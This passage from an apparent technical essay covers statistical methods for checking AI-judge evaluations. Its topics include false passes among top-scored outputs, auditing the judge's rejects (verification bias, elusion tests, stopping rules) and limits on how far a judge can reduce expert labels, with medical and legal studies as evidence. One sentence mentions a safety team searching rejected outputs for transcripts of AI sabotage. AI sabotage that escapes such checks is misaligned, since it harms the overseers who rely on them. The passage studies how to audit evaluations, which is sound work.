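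Reading only the highest-scoring outputs won't necessarily avoid most false passes. Iyengar shows that, as the number of candidates grows, the chance that the top-scoring one is correct approaches the judge's precision at the very top of its range, which can be higher or lower than its average precision. On a set of competition mathematics problems, submitting the answer with the highest combined score from many judges succeeded 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for picking among answers that individual judges had accepted. On graduate-level science questions, the highest combined score succeeded only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge's verdict. *ROC-N-Reroll* (Dorner and colleagues, 2026) proves that results with few candidates generally can't predict results with many. Experts should therefore label some top-scoring outputs before the laboratory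 commits most of its budget to them.

Asking more judges doesn't reliably help either. A third of the wrong answers to the competition problems fooled at least six of eight judges. Replacing one judge's verdict with a majority of nine verdicts raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5.2% and of correct ones by 2.6%, which slightly lowers precision. On the science questions, the same change raised the success rate by up to 4.8 percentage points. Extra votes improve precision only if they increase the acceptance of correct answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of wrong ones.

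Nie and colleagues found a more promising way to reduce false passes in mathematical proofs. One model looks for possible errors, first in the whole proof and then in progressively smaller parts. Another examines each suspected error separately and decides whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. They compared this method with having a model vote 16 times on the whole proof, with both methods set to reject at most 5% of valid proofs. On average, their method let 46% fewer invalid proofs through to the experts, or 57% fewer after they trained the second model for its task.

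The improvement was smaller on research-level problems, where the share of invalid proofs rejected rose from 36% with voting to 58% with the method, or 62% with training. If 2% of proofs were valid, experts would need about 34 checks per valid proof with voting, 23 with the method and 20 with training. These figures may be slightly optimistic, because Nie and colleagues chose the cut-offs on the same proofs they used for the comparison. They deliberately used fairly weak models to imitate problems beyond a judge's own ability. With stronger models, the method found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints they examined. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after correction.

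### Near-duplicates

A model asked for many proofs of the same theorem may repeat the same argument. Similar outputs tend to get similar scores, so copies of one plausible mistake can fill the top of the ranking. The 95% chance of success in the invented pool depends on the 20 checks being independent. If the 20 outputs were four arguments, each written five times, the chance would fall to about 45%.

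Jin describes a remedy from engineering in which similar designs are grouped, one from each group is tested, and the result is used to estimate the others. The tested design can be the most typical of its group or the one with the best predicted result. Gräning and colleagues tried both versions, and neither was as dependable as ordinary pre-selection. Grouping had worked better in an earlier study, and they attributed this mainly to that study's surrogate, which combined several neural networks while theirs was a single one. But their test problems had smoothly varying designs, where near-duplicates are less wasteful because small changes can still bring improvement. The case for grouping seems stronger with proofs, because an expert who finds a fatal error in a shared step can reject the whole group, provided somebody confirms that every version depends on that step.

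Adding a second model for variety has limited benefit because models often fail on the same problems. Iyengar looked at two older models whose success rates on individual mathematics problems had a correlation of 0.80. Combining them raised the success rate by 1.6 percentage points, compared with the roughly five points expected if their failures had been independent.

### Keeping some checks for random outputs

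Experts who read only the top of the ranking cannot estimate the share of good outputs in the whole pool, however they weight their labels. Their labels also understate how well the judge's scores track quality. In the example with 1,000 candidates, the correlation between score and quality is 0.7 overall but only about 0.3 among the top 20, because their scores are all similar. A laboratory that measured R² on those 20 would get about 0.1 instead of the 0.49 for the whole pool, and might discard a useful judge. Ulmer and colleagues have the same problem, because they measure the surrogate only on designs it selected and assume that the result also holds for those it screened out.

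Reserving some checks for outputs drawn at random from the whole pool addresses both problems and makes the search only slightly worse. In the example with 1,000 candidates, if an expert checks the judge's top 15 and five random ones instead of the top 20, the expected quality of the best one found falls by about 0.03 standard deviations. In the invented pool, using five of the 20 checks on random outputs instead of shortlisted ones lowers the chance of finding a good output from 95% to 91%.

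The evidence is mixed on whether random checks also help the search itself. Preen and Bull cite earlier work by Bull, who found that testing both the top-scoring design and a random one was significantly better than testing only one or the other. In their own experiment, they printed one top-scoring and one random turbine in each round of the earlier surrogate method, but only top-scoring turbines with pre-selection, and pre-selection performed better. The random turbines don't explain the whole difference, because the top-scoring turbines alone still averaged 2,303 revolutions per minute with pre-selection and 2,087 with the earlier method.

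Five random labels provide very little information about a single pool. When 2% of outputs are good, all five sampled outputs will be bad about nine times in ten. But a laboratory that labels five random outputs from each of 60 similar pools will have 300 labels, enough to estimate the overall base rate to within about 1.6 percentage points.

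## Checking a sample of what the judge rejected

Experts who check only the outputs a judge passed will never find the good ones it rejected. That is a serious problem for a doctor screening for cancer, a lawyer who must hand over every relevant document, or a researcher collecting all the evidence on a treatment. People in these fields have long argued that experts should also check a random sample of the rejects, even though nearly all of those checks will confirm the rejection.

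### Why sensitivity looks perfect

Medical researchers call the problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy, the definitive check, only for men whose PSA level is above a threshold, so they know little about how many men below it have cancer.

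Suppose experts label the whole shortlist in the invented pool of 10,000 and nothing else. They would have these labels:

| | Truly good | Truly bad |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 160 | 980 |
| Judge rejects | 0 | 0 |

Sensitivity calculated from this table is 160/160, or 100%, and specificity is 0/980, or 0%. Any judge whose shortlist contained both good and bad outputs would get the same two figures. In practice, doctors also check some patients who test negative, so the published figures are less extreme, but *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that sensitivity is still too high and specificity too low. This mistake, called verification bias, used to be common. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

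*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a correction that Begg and Greenes published in 1983, which uses the cases that doctors verified to estimate how many of the others have the disease. Suppose experts also label a random 5% of the rejects, or 443 outputs, and find two good ones. Simply adding these labels to the table gives a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 31%. The correction assumes that the unchecked rejects resemble the checked ones, so it multiplies the counts of checked rejects by 20. This gives 40 good and 8,820 bad rejects, and recovers the true sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90%. The assumption is safe if experts choose the rejects at random, but not if they pick the ones that look promising.

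The correction is unreliable when the sample contains only a few misses. In about 13% of random samples of 443, experts would find no good outputs, and the corrected sensitivity would still be 100%. In another 14%, they would find four or more, and the corrected sensitivity would be 67% or lower.

Researchers now face the same difficulty when language models screen scientific papers. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compared people and language models on 1,131 titles and abstracts. Reviewers read 859 of the papers in full and judged 316 eligible. They could not obtain another 63, and did not seek the remaining 209 because the screening had ruled them out. The best model workflow kept 83.9% of the 316, which Figalová and colleagues call "operational" recall because nobody knows how many of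 the unread papers were eligible. If a tenth of the 209 were eligible, a workflow that kept 262 of the 316 and none of the 209 would have a recall of 78%, not 83%. One reviewer had already removed 4,160 records by title alone, and the study did not evaluate those decisions.

*LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) recommends that researchers running such studies report all four cells of the table and the share of eligible papers lost. They can fill in the bottom row only by checking rejected papers.

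### What a clean sample proves

Suppose experts check n random rejects and find nothing good. If a share r of the rejects were good, the probability of such a clean sample would be (1 − r)^n. The highest rate that the result leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound rises to about 4.7/n if experts find one good output, and to about 6.3/n if they find two.

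In the invented pool, finding no good outputs in a random sample of 300 rejects would put the share of good outputs among all rejects below 1%. Up to about 89 of the 8,860 rejects could still be good. Since the shortlist contains 160 good outputs, recall could be as low as 64%. The judge actually rejected 40 good outputs, but about a quarter of random samples of 300 would include none of them.

If Feng and colleagues had checked a random 60 of their 488 unreviewed Erdős problems and found no solutions, the verifier could still have missed as many as 22 or 23, more than the 13 solutions the team found. To show that it had missed fewer than 13, they would have needed to check about 100 problems and find no solutions. That is about half the number of answers the team read from the shortlist, so the audit would have been feasible.

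### The elusion test in legal review

In American lawsuits, each side must hand over the documents that are relevant to the other side's requests. The collections can run to millions of documents, so lawyers often use a model that learns from their decisions and ranks the rest. They read from the top until they find few relevant documents, then discard what they have not read. An elusion test, as ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation* explains, is a random sample of that discard pile. The share of relevant documents in it, the elusion rate, gives an estimate of recall:

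recall ≈ relevant documents found / (relevant documents found + elusion rate × size of the discard pile).

A judge can have a low elusion rate and still reject a large share of the good outputs. In the invented pool, the elusion rate is 0.45%, but the judge rejects a fifth of the good outputs. A judge that rejected everything would have an elusion rate of 2% and a recall of zero. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020) make the same point about scientific papers in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*. The number of misses depends on the size of the discard pile as well as on the rate.

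The test also relies on people having correctly labelled everything they read. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives a hypothetical case with five million documents. Reviewers read one million and mark 250,000 as relevant. A sample of 2,000 from the unread four million contains 40 relevant documents, which implies 80,000 misses and a recall of 76%. But when random samples of the documents already read are checked again, 10% of those marked relevant turn out to be irrelevant, and 40% of those marked irrelevant turn out to be relevant. Correcting for these errors lowers recall to 37%. Douglas Forrest, who wrote the article, advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests, and he chose large error rates. But he also cites a real comparison from 2024 in which the elusion method overstated recall by between 16 and 36 percentage points in the five instances he quotes.

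Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes in detail a test that the law firm Redgrave published in June 2026, using 45,004 documents from a public archive about opioids. In one review, 24 people worked with a conventional ranking model. Their elusion sample contained no relevant documents, so the standard check estimated recall at 100%. An expert then labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole collection, without knowing how the review had treated each one. Measured on these labels, recall was 64%. The reviewers had read many of the missing documents and wrongly marked them irrelevant, so those documents were never in the discard pile from which the elusion sample was drawn. A generative AI tool reached 88% recall on the same labels, with more false passes, and took 18 hours of one lawyer's time instead of 1,123 hours of human review.

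The expert found only 73 relevant documents in the sample, so the margins of error are roughly 11 points for the human review and seven for the AI tool. The gap between 64% and 100% is far too large to be due to chance. The comparison covers one collection and one review team, so we can't conclude much from it about how people and language models compare in general. But it is strong evidence against testing only the discarded documents.

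eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) reports that a court reached the same conclusion in a case about insulin prices. The court rejected a company's plan to rely on an elusion set and ordered the company to sample from all the documents. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, also recommends a single sample across the whole collection when a review mixes several methods, even though three of its authors work for a company that sells review software.

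Lawyers in an antitrust case agreed on a procedure, which they submitted to the court with their *Joint Progress Report* (2026). It requires random samples of 400 documents that the review found relevant, 400 that people rejected and 1,200 that the software rejected. A lawyer who knows the case labels all 2,000 without being told which group each came from. Otherwise, knowing that a document was rejected might lead the lawyer to expect it to be irrelevant. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* that a recall estimate is valid only if the labels behind it are independent of the review.

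The agreed target is 70% recall, but the lawyers must also consider how important the missed documents are and whether they add anything new. Considering these is sensible partly because the recall estimate is rough. If experts checked 1,200 random rejects from the invented pool, they would usually find between two and nine good outputs. Finding two would give a recall estimate of 92%, and finding nine would give 71%, when the true figure is 80%.

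### Deciding when to stop

When a judge ranks outputs, experts can keep reading until they have found nearly all the good ones, but they need a way to tell when they have. One simple method is to estimate the total at the start from a random sample. *When to stop reviewing* describes reviewers who read 100 random studies out of 10,000, find five relevant, estimate that 500 are relevant overall, and plan to stop once they have found that many. A 95% confidence interval for the true total runs from about 160 to 1,130. If the total is 300, they will read everything without reaching 500, and if it is 1,000, they will stop after finding only half the relevant studies.

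Callaghan and Müller-Hansen simulated such rules on 21 collections of papers, with a target of finding 95% of the relevant ones. Estimating the number of relevant papers at the start missed the target in about 40% of runs, and so did stopping after 50 irrelevant papers in a row. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 96 published reviews that excluded papers automatically and found that 57 gave no stopping criterion.

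Callaghan and Müller-Hansen propose a statistical test instead. Reviewers eventually leave the ranking and read the remaining papers in random order. After each paper, a program calculates the smallest number of relevant papers among those remaining that would put recall below the target. It then calculates the probability of finding so few by chance if there were that many. Reviewers stop when this probability falls below 5%. A poor ranking then means more reading but does not lower recall. In the simulations, the method missed the target in 3.3% of runs and saved 15% of the reading on average. Stopping after 50 irrelevant papers saved 41%, but much of that came from stopping too early.

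Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, start with a random sample that contains a set number, r, of good outputs. A separate team then reads down the judge's ranking and stops once it has come across j of them. For a recall target t and 95% confidence, j is the smallest number that satisfies

sum from k = 0 to j − 1 of C(r, k) × t^k × (1 − t)^(r − k) ≥ 0.95,

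where C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from r. With 14 good outputs and a target of 80%, the team has to find all 14. If recall were still below 80%, the chance of having found every one would be at most 0.8^14, or 4.4%.

A larger sample lets the team stop earlier, before it has found all the known good outputs. The table shows three of the options Lewis and colleagues calculated for 80% recall. For each option, it lists the average recall at the stopping point and the number of random checks the sample would take if 2% of a large pool were good.

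| Good outputs in the sample | Number the team must find | Average recall on stopping | Random checks for the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 93% | about 700 |
| 30 | 28 | 90% | about 1,500 |
| 129 | 111 | 85% | about 6,450 |

The smallest sample does not always require the least review, because the last few good outputs can be very far down the ranking. In one of nine searches that Lewis and colleagues simulated, the longest of 100 runs with 14 known documents took 14 times as much review as the longest run with 30. If the team must find every known output before stopping, one labelling mistake could also keep it reading to the end.

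Lewis and colleagues warn against a common shortcut in which reviewers test a sample of the rejects, resume reviewing if they find anything good, and repeat this until a sample contains nothing good. Each test is another chance to draw such a sample by luck. If the laboratory in the invented example drew up to four samples of 300 rejects, it would have about a 70% chance of getting one with nothing good in it while nearly all 40 misses were still in the pile. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's rule also involves repeated testing without a formal correction. They think this matters little in practice because their simulations met the target often enough, but the rule that Lewis and colleagues propose has a proof.

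### The cost when misses are rare

All these methods need many expert checks when good outputs are scarce. Yang, Lewis and Frieder's *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) gives an example in which estimating recall requires a random sample with about 385 relevant documents. If 1% of the collection is relevant, reviewers must read about 38,500 documents to find that many. The invented pool contains only 200 good outputs, so such a sample is impossible.

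Showing that the judge has high recall takes many checks, even if experts find no good outputs in the sample of rejects. The next table assumes that experts have found 160 good outputs on the shortlist and want 95% confidence.

| Recall to prove | Most good outputs the rejects may contain | Clean random checks of rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | about 620 |
| 90% | 17 | about 1,360 |
| 95% | 8 | about 2,510 |
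| 99% | 1 | about 6,880 |

The rejects in the invented pool contain 40 good outputs, so experts could not prove 95% recall until they had found at least 30 of them, which would take about 6,500 random checks. One of Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's collections had a similar problem, although its ranking was excellent. Reviewers had found 45 of 47 relevant papers after reading fewer than 1,000 of 5,999. To show 95% recall, they had to rule out three or more relevant papers among the remaining 5,029, which would take about 3,200 checks without finding a relevant paper.

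Defenders of auditing reply that experts can concentrate on rejects near the judge's cut-off, where good outputs are more likely to have been missed. Suppose the 860 highest-scoring rejects contain 30 of the 40 good outputs, and the other 8,000 contain ten. If experts check 100 of the first group and 200 of the second, instead of 300 rejects chosen at random, their chance of finding no good outputs falls from about 25% to 2%. If they also weight the results to correct for the unequal sampling, the variance of the estimated number of misses falls by about 45%.

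This works well for finding misses where the laboratory expects them, but it makes unexpected misses harder to rule out. In the example, if 200 checks among the 8,000 low-scoring rejects found no misses, there could still be about 120 there. If 300 random checks among all the rejects found none, there could still be 89 in total. A laboratory that worries about confident mistakes should keep a substantial share of the audit for low-scoring outputs.

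Another option is to run a second judge on the rejects and send experts whatever it passes. If the second judge were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, it would pass 32 of the 40 missed outputs along with 882 bad ones. Experts would then find a good output about once in 29 checks instead of once in 222. But real judges share many of their errors. Figalová and colleagues ran the same model twice with the same instructions, and each run kept about 261 of the 316 eligible papers. Keeping every paper that either run kept would have raised recall from about 83% to 87%, which would still have missed roughly 40 eligible papers. If the errors had been independent, only about ten would have been missed. A different model might help more, but to find out, experts would still need to check a random sample of the outputs that both judges rejected.

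The easiest way to reduce the number of checks is to claim less. In the table, proving 80% recall takes a quarter as many clean checks as proving 95%, and the lawyers in the antitrust case accepted 70%. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) drops the recall target altogether. Reviewers stop when they have enough evidence for the decision they need to make, since a few large, high-quality studies often settle a medical question and small ones add little. This suits a laboratory that wants to know whether a model can solve a certain kind of problem at all, but it is much less suitable for a safety team looking for transcripts of sabotage, because a single one among the rejected outputs could change the team's decision.

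## How closely judges track experts on the strongest models' outputs

When experts label a random sample and the judge's scores are used only to make the estimate more precise, the judge can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most a fraction R². An R² of 0.9 could reduce 400 labels to 40, but an R² of 0.3 could reduce them only to 280. There is a theoretical reason to expect a modest R² for the newest models, because the judge is often no more capable than the model it is marking.

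### The factor-of-two limit

In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner and colleagues proved that an unbiased method that combines a judge's pass-or-fail verdicts with a random sample of pass-or-fail expert labels can reduce the number of expert labels needed by a factor of at most 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the squared correlation between the verdicts and the labels. They also proved that R² is at most one half if the judge agrees with experts no more often than the evaluated model is right, so such a judge can at best halve the number of expert labels needed.

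The reason is easiest to see with a judge that gives each output an accurate probability, t, of being good. The expected squared error on that output is t(1 − t)² + (1 − t)t², which simplifies to t(1 − t). If the judge instead passed the output at random with probability t, it would disagree with the expert with probability 2t(1 − t), exactly twice as much. Let a be the average rate of agreement under this random rule, and b the share of the model's outputs that are good. Then

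1 − R² = average squared error / (b(1 − b)) = (1 − a) / (2b(1 − b)).

If a is no higher than b, the right-hand side is at least 1/(2b), so the judge multiplies the effective number of expert labels by at most 2b. That factor is almost 2 for a model that is nearly always right and 1.6 for one that is right 80% of the time. Dorner and colleagues show that the same bound applies to judges that only pass or reject outputs, where a is their ordinary agreement rate, as long as a is at least 50%.

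Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, the judge agrees with experts on 80% of the answers, and the laboratory would need 400 expert labels without a judge. The saving depends on which errors the judge makes:

| Judge (80% agreement in each case) | Sensitivity | Specificity | R² | Expert labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never passes a bad answer | 75% | 100% | 0.375 | 250 |
| Equally accurate on good and bad answers | 80% | 80% | 0.26 | about 295 |
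| Passes everything | 100% | 0% | 0 | 400 |

Even a judge with high agreement and no bias may not reduce the number of expert labels needed. For example, if 95% of the outputs in a pool are good, a judge that passes a random 95% of the pool will agree with experts about 90% of the time.

The limit on these savings rises if the judge is more accurate than the model. A judge that makes half as many errors as the model could cut the number of expert labels needed by a factor of up to four, and one that makes a tenth as many could cut it by a factor of up to 20. Real judges will usually save less than this. For the model that is right 80% of the time, a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% makes half as many errors as the model, but it cuts the number of labels needed by a factor of only 2.1.

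The limit also applies when good outputs are rare, because swapping "good" and "bad" leaves R² unchanged. To save more than half the labels, the judge has to agree with experts more often than someone who always gave the more common verdict. In the invented pool, where 98% of outputs are bad, that means agreeing more than 98% of the time. A judge might fall short of that even if it is far better at mathematics than the model that wrote the proofs.

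For the same reason, a judge becomes less useful as models improve, even if its accuracy stays the same. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, R² is 0.64 when the evaluated model is right 50% of the time, 0.39 at 90%, and 0.25 at 95%.

### How far the limit reaches

The proof assumes that experts label a random sample and that the estimate uses nothing about an output except the judge's verdict. A laboratory can do better by sending experts a larger share of the shortlist than of the other outputs. In the invented pool, Neyman allocation halved the number of labels even though the judge's R² was only about 0.1. Graded scores can also help by raising R². For graded scores, Dorner and colleagues prove the limit only for the weighted correction, so another method might do slightly better.

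The limit also matters little for searches. In the example with 1,000 candidate designs, 20 expert checks with a judge whose R² was 0.49 were as effective as about 600 without one.

Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on leading models of 2024. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the judge answered the questions itself and its answers served as the answer key. With GPT-4, Claude Sonnet or Llama 3 70B as the judge, evaluating a model still took more than half as many labels as it would have without a judge, except for Llama 2 7B, by far the weakest model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts reduced the number of labels needed a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, evaluating Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge, took slightly less than half as many labels.

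They also looked for subjects in which a weaker judge might do better than its average. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the factor stayed below two in all 57 subjects. When those two models judged GPT-4, the factor exceeded two in six subjects with one judge and in one subject with the other.

The other main test used MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' replies. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) had encouraged many people to use AI judges by showing that strong models agreed with people over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. With GPT-4 as the judge, the factor still stayed below two for all six chatbots. Such a small factor is compatible with 80% agreement, which gives an R² of only 0.36 if good and bad verdicts are equally common and the judge is equally accurate on both.

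These models are long out of date, but the limit still applies to better ones because it depends on how accurate the judge is relative to the model it grades. A laboratory can reasonably hope to save more than half its expert labels if its best model judges a smaller, cheaper one, but it has much less reason to expect this if its best model judges its own outputs, unless judging an output is easier than producing it.

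### When a corrected judge beats experts alone

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, used a different correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests. Experts label a calibration set, the laboratory uses it to estimate the judge's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp), and then

corrected rate = (judge's pass rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

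In the invented pool this gives (0.114 + 0.9 − 1)/0.7, or 2%, which is correct. But when the judge is weak, the denominator is small and magnifies any error in the estimated sensitivity and specificity. With a large calibration set and unlimited judge scores, the corrected rate is at least as precise as the same number of expert labels alone only if

p(1 − p) ≥ [(1 − p)Sp(1 − Sp) + p·Se(1 − Se)] / (Se + Sp − 1)²,

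where p is the true share of good outputs. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85.4%, and even that is enough only when exactly half the outputs are good. At 90%, the share of good outputs must lie between about 17% and 83%.

This condition is equivalent to R² ≥ 1/2. The variance of the judge's verdicts equals the bracketed expression plus p(1 − p)(Se + Sp − 1)², and substituting this into the formula for R² turns the condition into 1/R² − 1 ≤ 1. A judge subject to the factor-of-two limit can therefore never make this correction more precise than expert labels alone.

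In work presented at a conference in 2026, Lee and colleagues estimated the sensitivity and specificity of seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous replies. None of the judges met the condition, but the stronger ones came closer.

Much of this problem comes from the correction Lee and colleagues use, so the finding is less damaging to judges than it seems. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that the simple correction, which adds the average gap between expert and judge, is more precise in large samples than theirs. The weighted version is more precise still. With an R² of 0.4, Lee and colleagues' correction would need 50% more expert labels than using experts alone, while the weighted correction would need 40% fewer.

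The test also provides little evidence about the strongest models. Every comparison involved Alpaca-13B, a weak model from 2023, and the votes came from ordinary users with different tastes, so even an excellent judge would disagree with many of them. On AlpacaEval, another collection of human preferences, GPT-4.1-mini did meet the condition when it estimated how often people preferred GPT-4's replies.

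Lee and colleagues chose their correction because it remains unbiased when the share of good outputs differs between the calibration set and the pool, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that both rates can differ greatly between evaluated models. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the sensitivity and specificity of the judge Gemma 4 31B added up to 1.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 1.18 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. R² can't exceed this sum minus one, so the judge could save up to 53% of the labels for Qwen but at most 18% for Gemma 3. Mistral Large, a judge from another company, showed a similar gap, with sums of 1.38 and 1.09, so the gap probably isn't due to Gemma 4 being too kind to a model from its own family.

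### When checking is easier than producing

Defenders of AI judges mainly dispute the assumption that judging an output is about as hard as producing it. Many people can follow a proof they could never have found. A laboratory can also give the judge help the evaluated model didn't have, such as a reference answer, detailed marking criteria or a tool that runs code.

Results on narrow, well-defined checks support this view. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used GPT-5.1 as a judge for tasks such as extracting a model's final diagnosis and determining whether a clinician's argument had changed it. A clinician checked each judge, and all had at least 95% precision and 96% recall. If half the items were positive, these figures would give an R² of about 0.83, and combining the judge with expert labels would give an estimate as accurate as one from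 nearly six times as many expert labels alone.

Giving the judge criteria that doctors already use can also help. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, the judge classified answers to patients' questions about surgery using the same framework as the physician reviewers. It agreed with them on 93.1% of answers, with a kappa of 0.85.

Proof checkers can take over the mathematical part of the judge's task, but the expert's verdict may depend on more than whether the mathematics is correct. In the Erdős run, a perfect checker of the mathematics alone would have passed 63 of the 200 gradable answers, but only 13 of those answered the intended question. Its R² with the verdict the team cared about would have been about 0.15, so estimating the success rate would still have required most of the expert checks.

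### Measurements from medicine

Several recent medical studies measure how closely judges track experts, but most report kappa or a rank correlation instead of R². For pass-or-fail verdicts, R² is at least the square of kappa. The same is true on a rating scale if kappa penalises disagreements by their squared size. The square of Spearman's rank correlation approximates R² reasonably well. Kendall's tau is usually smaller than Spearman's, so it needs converting to an ordinary correlation before squaring. If the data are roughly normal, a tau of 0.24 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37 and an R² of about 0.14. The next table uses these conversions to estimate how many expert labels, with unlimited judge scores, would match 400 expert labels without a judge.

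| Outputs being judged | Reported agreement | Approximate R² | Expert labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow checks of clinical conversations | precision 0.95, recall 0.96 | 0.83 | 70 |
| Answers about surgery | kappa 0.85 | 0.73 | 110 |
| Answers about eye conditions, accuracy | kappa 0.79 | 0.62 | 150 |
| German clinical answers | kappa 0.69 | 0.48 | 205 |
| Bangla medical answers | Spearman correlation 0.53 | 0.28 | 290 |
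| Answers about eye conditions, completeness | kappa 0.44 | 0.19 | 325 |
| Answers for Rwandan health workers | kappa 0.22, Kendall's tau 0.24 | 0.05 to 0.14 | 345 to 380 |

The two rows on eye conditions come from *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, in which one judge marked the same 640 answers for accuracy and completeness. The judge agreed with the senior ophthalmologist on accuracy more closely than a junior colleague did (the colleague's kappa was 0.66). On completeness, the judge's kappa was only 0.44, compared with the colleague's 0.57. A laboratory that measured the judge's agreement only on accuracy would plan for fewer than half the expert labels it needed to estimate completeness.

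The German figure is from *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), which compared nine judges with a panel of ten physicians on 3,800 sets of answers. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, did almost as well as an individual physician, who reached a kappa of 0.71. Even so, using it would only reduce the number of expert labels needed by about half. It is therefore much easier for a judge to match a human expert than to replace most of the expert labels.

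In *BanTMedQA* (2026), physicians and a judge scored answers to medical questions in Bangla and English. The judge gave GPT-5-Mini 80% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 82.5%, while the physicians gave them 58% and 66%. The judge overrated both models and reduced the difference between them from 8 points to 2.5.

### The Rwandan study

The weakest results come from *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026). The study used 524 questions of the kind that community health workers in Rwanda ask, with answers from five language models and local clinicians. Six other Rwandan clinicians and five AI judges rated the answers from one to five on 11 criteria, such as whether an answer left out important information or suited local conditions.

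The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, gave average scores equivalent to the clinicians' on four of the 11 criteria, and a weighted panel of judges did so on five. GPT-5 was consistently harsher than the clinicians, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was more lenient. A random sample of expert labels can correct these differences in average scores. But the number of expert labels saved depends on how closely the judge and clinician agree on individual answers, and the average kappa for individual answers was only 0.22.

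At this level, a judge may not be worth its small price. Williams and colleagues paid clinicians $9.17 per answer, about 75 times the cost of the most expensive judge. With that price ratio, a judge starts to save money at an R² of about 0.05, roughly the lower estimate in the table. A judge also can't reduce the number of expert labels needed if its scores don't vary, and on demographic bias the judges gave virtually every answer a perfect score, while clinicians disagreed about some of them.

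The expert labels are part of the problem. Pairs of clinicians had an average kappa of only 0.32, even though they discussed their larger disagreements, and no judge can reliably predict labels that depend heavily on who gives them. But the judges agreed much more closely with one another (0.53), so they probably applied a similar standard that differed from the clinicians'. A laboratory that took this agreement as evidence of accuracy would have been badly misled.

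The method of marking may also explain some of the gap. Williams and colleagues contrast their results with HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark on which GPT-4.1 matched experts on all 34 criteria tested. Doctors had written specific requirements for each HealthBench case, such as naming the right dose, and the judge only had to decide whether an answer met them. The judges in the Rwandan study applied general criteria with a simple prompt and four examples. Detailed requirements take expert time to write, but a laboratory can reuse them for every later model, so the expert time per evaluation falls.

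Judges also have trouble with some languages and clinical details. Most of the judges in the Rwandan study did worse in Kinyarwanda than in English. In *HealMed* (2026), the judge rated how well Japanese answers matched a reference answer and scored them more than a point lower than the experts did on a five-point scale. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes judges that confused chronic conditions with newly inferred ones and did not reliably detect invented facts in summaries.

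Medical results may not carry over to mathematics or code. Nie and colleagues reported error rates for their method of checking research-level proofs. Those rates correspond to an R² of about 0.33 if half the proofs are valid, but only about 0.02 if 2% are. The best current judges may do considerably better than the fairly weak models Nie and colleagues used.

### A test on current models

These figures don't show how closely judges track experts on the strongest models' outputs. The Rwandan answers came from models including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and the Bangla answers from models such as GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All four are well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

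A decisive study would have experts label a random sample of outputs from one of the strongest current models without seeing the judges' verdicts. Several judges would score the same outputs, both with and without reference answers and tools. The limit predicts an R² below one half unless the judge makes fewer errors than the model, so comparing the judges' scores with the experts' labels would show directly whether checking outputs is easier than producing them. Repeating the study with outputs from older and weaker models would show whether R² falls as models improve.

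If R² is near one half and the data are roughly normal, estimating it to within 0.05 takes about 770 expert labels for each evaluated model, and to within 0.1 about 190. If good outputs are rare, it would take many more. A second expert should also label some of the outputs independently, to help determine whether a low R² comes from a poor judge or from disagreement between experts.

Until somebody does this in a laboratory's own field, planning for an R² of 0.3 to 0.5 seems reasonable when good and bad outputs are both common and the criteria are clear. The laboratory would then need 50% to 70% of the labels it would need without a judge. It should plan for a much smaller reduction when good outputs are rare or experts often disagree with each other.

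## How often the judge must be checked again

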